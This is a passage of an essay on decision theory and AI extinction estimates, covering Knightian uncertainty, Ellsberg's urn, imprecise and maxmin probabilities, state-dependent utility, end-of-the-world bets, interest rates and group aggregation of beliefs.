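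Knight's wording allows either reading. He described an estimate as "somewhat like a probability judgement", which suggests that people have degrees of confidence about unique events. But he also thought that the mental processes behind estimates were unconscious and could not be studied, and he never said that estimates obey the rules of probability. The modern theories do not depend on Knight's authority, so it matters less which reading is correct.

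LeRoy and Singell also write that denying subjective probabilities means denying that people can choose consistently among lotteries. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty* replies that Knight and Keynes did deny this, and adds that "rational people do not bet on most things." This answers the Dutch book argument, because nobody can exploit a person who won't bet. The reply is less useful to a government, which will have some AI policy even if it passes no law.

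### The Cosmos Institute's essay on p(doom)

The most direct recent application of Knight's ideas to AI extinction is *Not Even Wrong*, an April 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute. It begins with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled his figure, the records would have shown that he was wrong. No similar evidence can correct an estimate of the probability of AI extinction. A forecaster could switch from imagining deceptive AI to imagining competition for resources and raise the estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and no observation would ever contradict either figure.

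The essay takes its main philosophical argument from Hájek, who holds that the reference-class problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. To give a unique event a probability, a person must first decide what sort of event it is. AI extinction could be a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence. The probability would differ with the description, and the writer sees no principled way to choose between them.

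A follower of de Finetti could reply that a credence only has to be coherent and needs no reference class. The writer accepts that this is consistent, but argues that a claim that can't be wrong about the world gives us no information about it. On this view, putting a number on AI extinction makes Knightian uncertainty look like risk, without the feedback that makes risk estimates trustworthy. Alexander's "shmrobability" does not solve this problem. If the number is only a rough heuristic, people should stop using it to calculate expected values, and if it is a serious input to policy, it has to meet the usual standards for policy inputs.

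The Cosmos Institute essay rejects p(doom) entirely as a way of thinking about AI risk. This is a stronger position than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who object mainly to governments relying on the figures. The essay's writer would rather researchers tested narrower claims, for example that a particular training method produces deceptive behavior.

The writer argues partly from how much the estimates differ, and imagines cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. We would certainly stop trusting them, but each could still have a definite credence, since their disagreement would show only that most of them were badly wrong. Savage's theorem also doesn't require that evidence can correct a person's probability. A person who rejects the theorem's conclusion needs a reason to reject one of its axioms, which the essay doesn't offer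 but Daniel Ellsberg did in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave the example of an urn containing 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the prizes depend on its color.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
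| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

When people choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4, they most often pick 1 and 4, according to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011). This holds across audiences with very different levels of training. Both of these bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for bet 1 and 2/3 for bet 4. The chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3 for bet 2, and anything from 1/3 to 1 for bet 3.

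No single probability fits both choices. Write P(R), P(B) and P(Y) for a person's probabilities of red, black and yellow. If they prefer bet 1 to bet 2 because they think it more likely to win, then

P(R) > P(B).

If they prefer bet 4 to bet 3, then P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y), and subtracting P(Y) from both sides gives

P(B) > P(R),

which contradicts the first inequality. The size of the prize and the person's attitude to risk make no difference, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The pair of choices also violates the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 are the same two bets with $100 added on yellow, so the change should not affect which one a person prefers.

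People's choices in Allais's gambles also violated the principle, but they knew the odds, so those choices raised doubts about how people value prizes, whereas Ellsberg's urn calls into question whether people have probabilities at all.

Suspicion that the experimenter has cheated explains the usual pair of choices only if the experimenter can change the urn's contents between them. Someone who suspects the experimenter of putting in very few black balls has a reason to choose bet 1, but also a reason to choose bet 3, because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones.

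A better explanation is that people care how much evidence they have. A person who had to give single figures would probably put both red and black at 1/3, but the figure for red is based on a count of the balls, while the figure for black is only the midpoint of the possible range. Alexander would keep the amount of evidence separate from the probability. But people who choose bets 1 and 4 treat the amount of evidence as a reason to prefer one bet to another, and a theory that gives red and black the same number can't account for that reason.

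### Savage's response

Savage said little about Ellsberg's urns in print. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, reconstructs his reaction from private letters. Ellsberg reported that Savage deliberately violated the axioms when he faced the urns in February 1958. Savage had also violated them in his answers to Allais, which he called an error and corrected, but he never disputed Ellsberg's account, even when de Finetti asked him about it. He told de Finetti in March 1962 that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say, and that he found it hard to clear his head about it. Two months later Ellsberg sent Savage his doctoral thesis, which Ellsberg described as a 400-page letter meant to change Savage's mind.

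Savage kept his axioms, partly because Ellsberg had no rival theory. William Fellner, an economist at Yale, had independently argued that people reasonably discount probabilities that rest on shaky judgments. Savage asked him which of the axioms seemed arbitrary. Fellner named the sure-thing principle but could not supply a replacement. Savage admitted that his assumptions were unsatisfactory in some ways but said they were almost the best he knew how to propose. In July 1963 he wrote that he trusted he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along". He died in 1971, before anyone had published an alternative with a full set of axioms.

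### What the experiments found

Researchers agreed early on that many people choose bets 1 and 4, but disagreed about whether people stand by those choices after thinking about them. Ellsberg tested colleagues at RAND and Harvard, and many kept their answers after reconsidering the theory. The Harvard statistician Howard Raiffa also saw people violate the axioms, but he reported that they became consistent once he presented the problems differently, and concluded that people needed to be taught how to handle uncertainty. Ellsberg objected that Raiffa's presentation left out important information, and Fellner found that many very intelligent people kept their preference even after hearing both sides.

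Professionals show the same tendency. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia (2014), in *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, cite experiments in which insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous. In surveys, actuaries began with the expected loss and raised the price to allow for the ambiguity. Insurers could have a commercial reason to do this, because an insurer that misjudges an unfamiliar danger may make the same mistake on every policy it sells and so face many losses at once.

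The economists Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. They report in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020) that the policymakers generally preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. They also offered compound bets, in which a lottery with stated chances determines the odds of a second lottery. Such a bet can be reduced to a single probability by multiplication, so a person who avoids it may just find the calculation confusing. Policymakers with more quantitative training differed from the rest in their attitude to compound bets but not to unknown odds.

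Poor arithmetic therefore probably doesn't explain the preference for known odds. But the policymakers were betting on urns, not setting climate policy, and an experiment can't show that the preference is a good one. Savage could accept these findings and still say that people ought to choose differently. To answer him, a critic has to show that someone can choose as Ellsberg's subjects did and still follow a consistent rule.

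### Separate prices for buying and selling

De Finetti made a person name one price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket. In 1961 the British statistician Cedric Smith instead let a person name two prices, the highest they would pay for the ticket and the lowest at which they would sell it, and do nothing if the offer fell in between. Smith used the weather as an example. If he would bet at 2 to 1 on sun against rain, and at 1 to 4 on rain against sun, he regards sun as between two and four times as probable as rain. If those are the only possibilities, his probability of sun is between 67% and 80%, and he saw no need to be more precise.

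Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a catastrophe happens before 2050, and a person will buy it only below $0.01 and sell it only above $0.20. No opponent can make a Dutch book against them, because every trade they accept has a positive expected value at any probability between the two prices. At 10%, for example, the ticket is worth $0.10, so buying it for less than $0.01 has an expected gain of more than $0.09, and selling it for more than $0.20 has an expected gain of more than $0.10. Any combination of these trades also has a positive expected value at 10%, so it can't lose money in every case. The person doesn't have to believe that the probability is 10%, because the proof only needs some probability at which all their trades have a positive expected value.

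Their prices still have to be consistent with each other. Selling the ticket on the catastrophe for $0.20 has the same results as buying a ticket on its absence for $0.80, because both leave the person $0.20 richer if there is no catastrophe and $0.80 poorer if there is. So someone who sells the catastrophe ticket above $0.20 should also buy the no-catastrophe ticket below $0.80. Their highest buying prices for the two tickets, $0.01 and $0.80, then add up to $0.81. A total above $1 would expose them to a Dutch book.

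The statistician Peter Walley developed these rules into a general theory in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He called the highest buying price for a $1 ticket the lower probability and the lowest selling price the upper probability. One of his rules replaces de Finetti's rule for events that cannot happen together. If a person would pay up to $0.02 for a ticket on an engineered disease and up to $0.01 for one on nuclear war, they must be willing to pay at least $0.03 for a ticket that covers both. They may be willing to pay more. For example, someone facing Ellsberg's urn might pay almost nothing for a $1 ticket on black or for one on yellow, but $0.60 for a ticket on "black or yellow".

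A person can therefore be coherent, in the sense of never accepting bets that together guarantee a loss, without having a single probability. De Finetti got a single number because he required people to name one price at which they would take either side of a bet. Lindley demanded that critics name the axiom they reject, and people who decline to give a number can point to this requirement.

Smith's prices help only when the person is free to do nothing. If someone has to either buy or sell the ticket at $0.10, the prices of $0.01 and $0.20 don't determine which they should do. Two later theories provide a way to choose.

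### The maxmin rule

The Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the first of these in 1989. In their theory a person has a set of probabilities, C, and judges each act by its expected utility under whichever member of the set is least favorable to that act. If U is the utility of a consequence and f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s, the value of the act is

V(f) = the minimum, over every P in C, of Σ P(s) × U(f(s)).

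The person then chooses the act with the highest value, which is why economists call this the maxmin rule.

Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn gives red a probability of 1/3 and considers every probability of black from 1/4 to 5/12, with yellow making up the rest. They value each $100 bet at its least favorable probability, and their utility is proportional to money. Bet 1 is then worth $33.33, and bet 4 is worth $66.67. Bet 2 is worth $25, because the probability of black could be as low as 1/4. Bet 3 loses only on black, which could have a probability as high as 5/12, so it is worth 7/12 of $100, or $58.33. The person therefore chooses bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3, as most people do. No single probability can describe their judgments, because they value bet 2 as if the probability of black were 1/4 and bet 3 as if it were 5/12.

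The set in this example leaves out many possible urns, including one with no black balls. If it included them all, bet 2 would be worth nothing to the person, who wouldn't pay a cent for a $100 ticket on black, and hardly anyone is that cautious. The width of the set seems to reflect how cautious a person is as well as what they know, so an observer who inferred the set from their choices would not learn exactly what they believe about the urn.

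Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness and transitivity, since the rule gives every act a value and any two values can be compared. They weaken the independence axiom, which takes the place of the sure-thing principle in their framework. Under the full axiom, two equally good acts remain equally good when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third act.

The person in the example breaks that rule. They value a $100 ticket on black and a $100 ticket on yellow at $25 each. Suppose they choose one and toss a fair coin. On heads they keep it, and on tails they swap it for a ticket on black. If they chose black, they hold a ticket on black either way, worth $25. If they chose yellow, their chance of winning is half of P(Y) plus half of P(B), which is exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the arrangement is worth $33.33. The possible switch to black protects them against an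 urn with few yellow balls. A fixed $20 on tails would not protect them in this way, and both arrangements would be worth $22.50. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only where the third act has the same result in every state, like the fixed $20.

They also assume that a person never dislikes this kind of protection, so if two acts are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them must be at least as good as either. From these and some technical assumptions, they prove a representation theorem like Savage's. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the person follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The set is unique if it must include its own boundary and every average of its members.

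This is the sort of system Savage had asked Fellner for. Zappia suggests that the axiom Savage wanted was arguably the one in a related theory that Schmeidler published in the same year, where the weights a person gives to events don't have to add up to 1. Either way, the objection that nobody has a rigorous alternative no longer holds. Savage could still object that weakened independence is less attractive than the sure-thing principle, and the coin toss shows what a person has to accept to disagree with him.

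The rule can also be very pessimistic. Suppose the town council, which can spend 2 units on a barrier against a flood that would cost 50, considers every probability of a flood from 0.1% to 4.1%. At nearly all of these, the barrier costs more than the expected loss from a flood. But at 4.1% the expected loss is 2.05, slightly more than the barrier costs, so a council that follows the maxmin rule will build it.

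### Bewley's theory of the status quo

The American economist Truman Bewley instead kept independence and gave up completeness in "Knightian Decision Theory", which he first circulated in 1986. A person in his theory also has a set of probabilities, but prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. If one act has the higher expected utility under some of the probabilities and the other act does under the rest, the person has no preference between them, which is not the same as being indifferent.

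A person with no preference still has to do something, so Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which someone who already has a plan keeps it unless they prefer an alternative. Suppose the council considers every probability of a flood from 1% to 20%. The barrier is worth its cost at 20% but not at 1%, so the council can't rank the two options and leaves the river as it is. Under the maxmin rule, a council with the same set of probabilities would consider only the 20% and build the barrier.

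If the town already had a barrier that cost 2 units to maintain, Bewley's council would keep it, because abandoning it wouldn't be better at every probability in the set. Two councils with identical beliefs and values can therefore adopt different policies because of what their predecessors did. Some people will see this as sensible caution, while others will find it arbitrary because the river is equally dangerous in both towns.

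Bewley's theory permits the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment but doesn't predict them. Neither bet 1 nor bet 2 is better under every probability in the set used before. A person who already holds a ticket on red or black won't swap it for one on the other color. If they hold neither, the theory doesn't determine which they should take.

### What each theory gives up and what its choices reveal

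The table shows what an observer could learn about the council's view of the flood under each theory. The entry for Bewley's theory covers the case where there is no barrier yet. The entries for Smith's and Walley's theories, which deal with prices, use the ticket on the catastrophe.

| Theory | What it gives up | What a choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | Nothing | If the council builds, its probability is at least 4%. If not, its probability is at most 4%. |
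| Smith and Walley | A single price for buying and selling | If a person refuses both to buy and to sell at some price, that price lies within their range of probabilities. |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler | Independence, except where the added act has the same result in every state | If the council builds, the highest probability in its set is at least 4%. If not, every probability in its set is at most 4%. |
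| Bewley | Completeness | If the council builds, every probability in its set is above 4%. If not, at least one is 4% or lower. |

Choices remain informative in every theory, so people who don't use a single probability still have views about likelihood. But the same decision can reflect very different views. When a council doesn't build flood defences, an observer who assumes Savage's theory will conclude that it thinks a flood is unlikely. Under Bewley's theory, the council may think the chance of a flood could be 20%, and have decided not to build only because it could not rule out 1%. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which theory the council follows.

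### De Finetti on imprecise probabilities

De Finetti knew that most people's opinions are vague. In a 1931 essay he compared making them precise to measurement in physics, where scientists replace what they feel and see with an imaginary world of exact quantities. He proposed replacing his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious person who could grade beliefs exactly. He worried that ranges become less useful as people combine them. Suppose the chance that a doctor will visit a patient is between 80% and 95%, and the chance that the doctor can cure the patient after arriving is between 25% and 40%. The chance of both is then between 20% and 38%. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, and a chain of five steps, like the one a reader used to estimate the risk of an AI takeover, would usually widen the range further.

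He and Savage answered Smith in a long 1962 paper in Italian. They doubted that a person who can't name one exact probability is any better placed to name two exact limits. They also argued that a range describes an observer's ignorance of someone's opinion, not the opinion itself. For example, if we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can place its area between two limits, but the triangle still has a definite area.

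That comparison assumes that a person has an exact credence in AI extinction before anyone asks, just as a triangle has an area before anyone measures it. Smith disputed that assumption, and it isn't clear that it's true.

De Finetti and Savage had a more concrete objection, which Vicig and Seidenfeld retell in euros. A vendor sells 100 tickets that each pay €100 if some event happens, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 at the same prices that each pay €100 if it doesn't. Someone who gives the event a probability of 63% buys the 63 cheapest tickets on it and the 37 cheapest against it, for a profit of €3,581 if it happens and €981 if it doesn't. De Finetti and Savage assumed that someone who gives a range of 53% to 73% would buy only 53 tickets on the event and 27 against it, since only those are worth their price at every probability in the range. That person's profit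 is €3,491 or €891, which is €90 less in either case.

Vicig and Seidenfeld reply that it is wrong to assume the person compares each ticket separately with buying nothing. That method gives the right answer for someone with one probability but not for someone with a range. Such a person can compare whole bundles of tickets, and should reject any bundle that another one beats in every case. They are then free to buy the same 63 and 37 tickets. This seems a good answer when all the tickets are on sale at once. The philosopher Adam Elga later raised a similar objection about bets that arrive one after another, where comparing bundles is harder.

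The 1962 paper also contains concessions. Savage had complained to de Finetti that their draft made it sound as if effort could always remove imprecision, which did not match his own experience. He said he could give a probability for many serious events, such as total war in the near future, only with ample uncertainty. De Finetti replied that he and Savage claimed only that people could reach an adequate approximation, and that if this was not good enough, no other method would do better.

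De Finetti was more accommodating toward Knight than his reputation suggests. In 1967 de Finetti, who had worked for 15 years as an actuary at the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, gave his own account of the distinction between risk and uncertainty. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* translates this account. He wrote that what Knight called risks are cases in which different people's probabilities roughly agree, so that insurers can settle on a premium. Where opinions differ widely, a market may fail to form even if each person has an exact probability. He thought the difference was a matter of degree and declined to use Knight's terms. By this standard AI extinction is an extreme case of uncertainty, since researchers' answers have ranged from 0% to 100%.

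De Finetti and Savage also accepted that a set of probabilities can properly describe a group that has to decide together. Each member may have a definite credence, but the members' credences differ, and the theory gives no rule for combining them into one. According to Zappia, Savage concluded in *The Foundations of Statistics* that such a group would have to fall back on the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which selects the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, and de Finetti independently reached the same conclusion.

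## Why a policy choice may not reveal a probability

Choices can be hard to interpret even without Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an official has one exact credence in AI extinction and satisfies all of Savage's axioms. An observer may still be unable to work out that credence from the official's decisions, because each decision also depends on what the official values and what they expect the policy to achieve.

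### Three officials who reject the same policy

Three officials all reject a $100 billion AI policy, because each estimates its expected benefit at $33 billion.

| Official | Probability of extinction | Share of the risk removed | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 10% | $3.3 quadrillion |
| B | 1% | 0.1% | $3.3 quadrillion |
| C | 1% | 10% | $33 trillion |

Official A thinks extinction is very unlikely. Official B thinks it is a hundred times more likely than A does, but expects the policy to achieve almost nothing. Official C values each American life at only $100,000, though that is twice the value per life that Posner used for deaths from the largest asteroid. An observer who assumed that all three shared A's values and expectations of the policy would wrongly conclude that B and C, like A, put the probability below 0.03%.

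An official's vote also depends on how much they care about future people. Official A counts only Americans alive today. If A also counted future generations, and thought losing them nine times as bad as losing the present one, the policy's expected benefit would rise to $330 billion. A would then vote for it without changing their mind about the danger.

A defender of the inference can reply that values are easier to discover than credences. An official who uses the standard $10 million per life for road accidents and only $100,000 for AI has some explaining to do. That is a good answer to C. With the loss fixed at $3.3 quadrillion, rejecting the policy on grounds of cost implies that the official expects it to lower the probability of extinction by less than

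$100 billion / $3.3 quadrillion ≈ 0.003 percentage points.

This does limit what the official believes about the policy's effect. A and B both expect the policy to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, although their probabilities of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what share of the risk each thinks the policy would remove, and people have no better evidence about that than about extinction itself.

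Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions on AI raise the risk is an even harder case. Someone who held this view and put the risk at 50% would have more reason to reject the restrictions than someone who put it at 1%, so rejecting them doesn't show that a person's probability is below any particular level. The defender's reply therefore works only when people agree on what a policy would do, as when everyone knows a barrier will stop the flood.

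### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Savage's theorem addresses this problem by using a person's preferences among all possible acts instead of a single vote. Those preferences determine a unique probability only if each prize is worth the same to the person in every state. If a prize can be worth more in some states than in others, economists call the person's utility state-dependent.

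Suppose a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the winter is hard and one that pays $100 if it is mild, and remains so whatever the prize. By Savage's method, they give each kind of winter a probability of 1/2. But they may think a hard winter has a probability of only 1/3, and value money twice as much then because they will have heating bills to pay. The hard-winter ticket is then worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and the mild-winter ticket is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so they are still indifferent.

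Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this is always possible. Let p be the probability Savage's method gives each state s, let u be the utility of a prize, and let q be any other probability that gives every state some chance. For any act f,

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(f(s)).

The right-hand side is also an expected utility, with probability q and a utility that differs from state to state by the factor p(s) / q(s). The two sides are always equal, so they rank all acts identically, and no choice can show which account of the person is true. Drèze (2018) writes in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* that in standard models only the products of probabilities and utility scales matter to decisions. In the similar case of officials A and B, an observer might have separated the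 two numbers by watching more votes, but watching more choices among prizes does not help here.

Savage's axioms allow the second account. Someone with heating bills still prefers $100 to $50 in both kinds of winter, which is all the third axiom requires. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls it a "convention" to assume that a prize has the same utility in every state. The convention is harmless for small bets on horse races, since a dollar is worth about the same whichever horse wins.

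Extinction is the extreme case, because money is worth nothing to anyone afterwards. Nobody would pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 million after human extinction, whether they put the probability at 1% or 90%. Now take a ticket that pays $1 if humanity survives, with all payments made on the settlement date. Someone with credence p in extinction gains 1 − q by buying it at price q if humanity survives, and loses q, which is then worthless, if it doesn't. The price is fair when

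(1 − p) × (1 − q) − p × 0 × q = 0,

so q is $1 for every p below 100%. The person prices extinction at $0 and survival at $1. These prices add up to $1, so no opponent can make a Dutch book against them, and they reveal nothing about p.

In Savage's theory, a state in which a person does not care which prize they get is called "null" and has probability zero. Money is no use to anyone if humanity is extinct, so an observer who inferred probabilities from bets for money would conclude that everyone is certain humanity will survive.

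### Ways to separate belief from value

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze proposed a solution in 1961. He wrote that a subjective probability can be defined precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker", meaning that people reveal more through their choices when they can influence which state occurs.

Suppose a town can leave the chance of a flood at 10% or reduce it to 5% at no cost. An observer suggests that the town really thinks the chances are 20% and 10%, and that money is worth half as much to it in a flood as everyone assumed. Under both options, the chance of a flood multiplied by the value of money in a flood stays the same. But the chance of no flood is then 80% instead of 90% under the first option, and 90% instead of 95% under the second. To keep the product for a dry year the same too, money in a dry year would have to be worth 9/8 as much as before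 under the first option and 19/18 as much under the second. The observer's suggestion is therefore impossible if the value of money can depend on the weather but not on the town's choice.

Governments can influence whether AI causes extinction, as the method requires. But the method assumes that influence is free, or costs the same however people use it, and restrictions on AI differ greatly in cost. It also needs prizes that matter in every state. Baccelli sets aside the states where they don't, called null states, and says that the available solutions make little progress on them.

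Baccelli's result is awkward for the coherence argument because it suggests that choices reveal beliefs best when a person has no single probability. Someone who follows the maxmin rule judges each act by the probability in their set that is least favorable to it. That probability changes from act to act, much as it would if their acts could influence events. Under certain assumptions, their choices can identify the whole set, whereas the choices of someone who maximises expected utility can never identify their single probability. The result remains awkward even though the assumptions are demanding and the set may reflect caution as well as belief.

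Another reply is to ask people more questions. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds preferences over imaginary lotteries that specify the chance of each combination of state and prize. A person might say whether they prefer an even chance of a hard winter with $100 or an even chance of a mild winter with $150. Because the odds are given, the answers show only how much money is worth to the person in each kind of winter. An observer can then work out the person's probabilities from their real bets.

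This seems the best of the replies, and part of it applies to extinction. An official who won't estimate the risk from AI may still be willing to say how much the country should pay to remove a known 1% risk of extinction from some other source. That would put a value on the loss, though it wouldn't show how well an AI policy would work. But the inference would then depend on what the official says as well as what the government does, whereas de Finetti and Savage had hoped to need only choices.

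### Bets on the end of the world

Another way to deal with worthless prizes is to pay one side in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of AI extinction are fanciful, made such a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

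If Yudkowsky valued money in 2030 as highly as money in 2017, accepting would imply that (1 − p) × $200 was no more than $100, so p was at least 50%. But most people prefer to have money sooner. If he discounts future money at a real rate of i a year, then over 13 years he should accept when

p ≥ 1 − (1 + i)¹³ / 2.

At a real interest rate of 2% a year, the lower limit is 35%, and at 4% it is about 17%. At 5.5% it is zero, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan made the same point when he called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The formula gives an upper limit for Caplan, so at 4% his acceptance implies a probability of at most about 17%.

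The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage if the world ended either. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at a real rate of 4%, he would have owed about $167 in 2030, and only if the world survived. Those terms are better than owing Caplan $200 on the same condition, whatever the probability of extinction. The figure of 17% therefore makes sense only if Yudkowsky discounts the future at 4% and could not have borrowed on better terms than Caplan's.

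Yudkowsky also had a motive for betting that no formula includes. He had just lost two large bets, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and the other on the 2016 US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence, and that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". One commenter noted that no one could infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from his acceptance, since he plainly hoped to lose.

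Caplan has since made the same bet for larger sums with Greg Colburn (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colburn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. With less than four years to run, discounting matters much less, and at a discount rate of 4% a year, the lower limit is a little over 40%. But doubling a debt in under four years means paying a real interest rate of at least 19%, which makes Sumner's question even harder to answer. A person with ordinary credit could borrow the money at a lower rate, and would accept Caplan's terms only for some other reason, such as publicity.

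Caplan adds that he has never met anyone worried about AI who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they would if they believed what they say. This is a fair objection to someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die within three years, but much less fair to someone who puts the risk at 20% over a decade. That risk is about 2.2% a year, so it should raise their annual discount rate by about 2.2 percentage points. A personal loan at a real rate of 8% would still be a bad deal for most such people, so not borrowing shows very little about how likely they think extinction is.

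### Reading expectations from interest rates

Financial markets involve far more money than Caplan's bets. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 AI Snake Oil essay suggested studying how strongly Meta resists laws that would make it liable for AI disasters, to see how it prices the risk. Another commenter replied that share prices can reflect the risk of a company's collapse but not the risk of human extinction. By that reasoning, even a 10% chance that Meta would kill everyone would not change its share price, because no shareholder would be left to bear the loss.

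The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the danger should appear in interest rates instead. Someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save, and neither does someone who expects to be much richer soon. If many people expect either, fewer will lend, and the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, will rise. In the simplest version of the theory,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time.

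The three economists then calculated what the 30-year real interest rate would be if investors believed a well-known forecast of AI progress. They assumed that the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, would be 2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They also assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone when it arrived and an 85% chance that growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. In their model, these beliefs raise the rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either investors overall thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or markets were badly wrong and investors who knew better could profit.

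The model is a poor guide to the probability of extinction in particular. When the economists raised the chance that transformative AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors certain of a boom would therefore demand nearly the same rate as investors certain of death.

A low rate counts against both, so it still sets an upper limit on the probability of extinction, which is useful for large and imminent risks. In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, while real rates in the economists' data never exceeded 5%. But the limit is too loose to settle most of the disagreement about extinction. A steady yearly risk of death adds roughly its own size to ρ. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median was 3% by 2100, which would add about 0.04 percentage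 points if the risk were spread evenly over the period. The superforecasters' 0.38% would add about 0.005. By comparison, the 30-year rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which the economists attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

They acknowledged that they had found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die young. But in both cases everyone else expected to live on, and lenders could still collect their debts.

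Other models cast doubt on the link between AI and interest rates. Maresca (2025) finds that rates could rise well before any breakthrough because households want to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, a motive unrelated to extinction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper by Maresca, in which AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% but lowers the safe interest rate to near zero. If rates can move either way, a low rate does not show that investors expect nothing to happen.

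The economists also considered a bet on higher rates. If AI killed everyone overnight, the market would never correct itself and the bet would never pay. Borrowing can pay off without a correction, because a borrower who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year expects to repay, on average, only half of an interest-free loan. But as with Caplan's bets, many investors who feared extinction might have no use for the extra money.

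### Whether a government can have a probability

A law combines the judgments of many legislators, much as an interest rate combines the expectations of many investors. Even if each legislator has an exact probability in mind and consistent values, the legislature as a whole may have neither.

Suppose two officials must decide together on the $100 billion policy, and both expect it to remove a tenth of the risk. One puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the loss at $50 trillion. The other puts the probability at 0.01% and the loss at $5 quadrillion. Each estimates the policy's benefit at $50 billion, so both vote against it. But if they averaged their probabilities (0.505%) and their losses ($2.525 quadrillion), they would estimate the benefit at about $1.3 trillion and adopt the policy. Their unanimous vote therefore doesn't prove that their average probability was low.

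Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this conflict is general. They considered rules that separately combine the members' probabilities into a group probability and their utilities into a group utility, which the group then uses to maximise expected utility. They required that the group accept any probability on which all members agree, and that it never choose an option when every member prefers another (the Pareto condition). Only dictatorial rules meet both requirements, meaning that the group adopts one member's probabilities whatever the others believe.

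Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for groups whose members all satisfy Savage's axioms. Only dictatorial rules work under weak versions of the Pareto condition and some technical restrictions, and no rule works under a stronger version. Other rules may exist without the technical restrictions, which concern how far the members' views differ.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the best reply in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, arguing that the Pareto condition is too strong. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, calling it off 0 and dying −5, and each is at least 85% sure he will win. At 85%, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both prefer to fight. Yet one of them must be badly mistaken. If a group gave their utilities equal weight, a duel would be worth (1 − 5) /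 2 = −2 whoever won, so no probability could make it worthwhile. To endorse the duel, the group would have to give one man more than five-sixths of the weight, which suggests why the theorems imply dictatorship.

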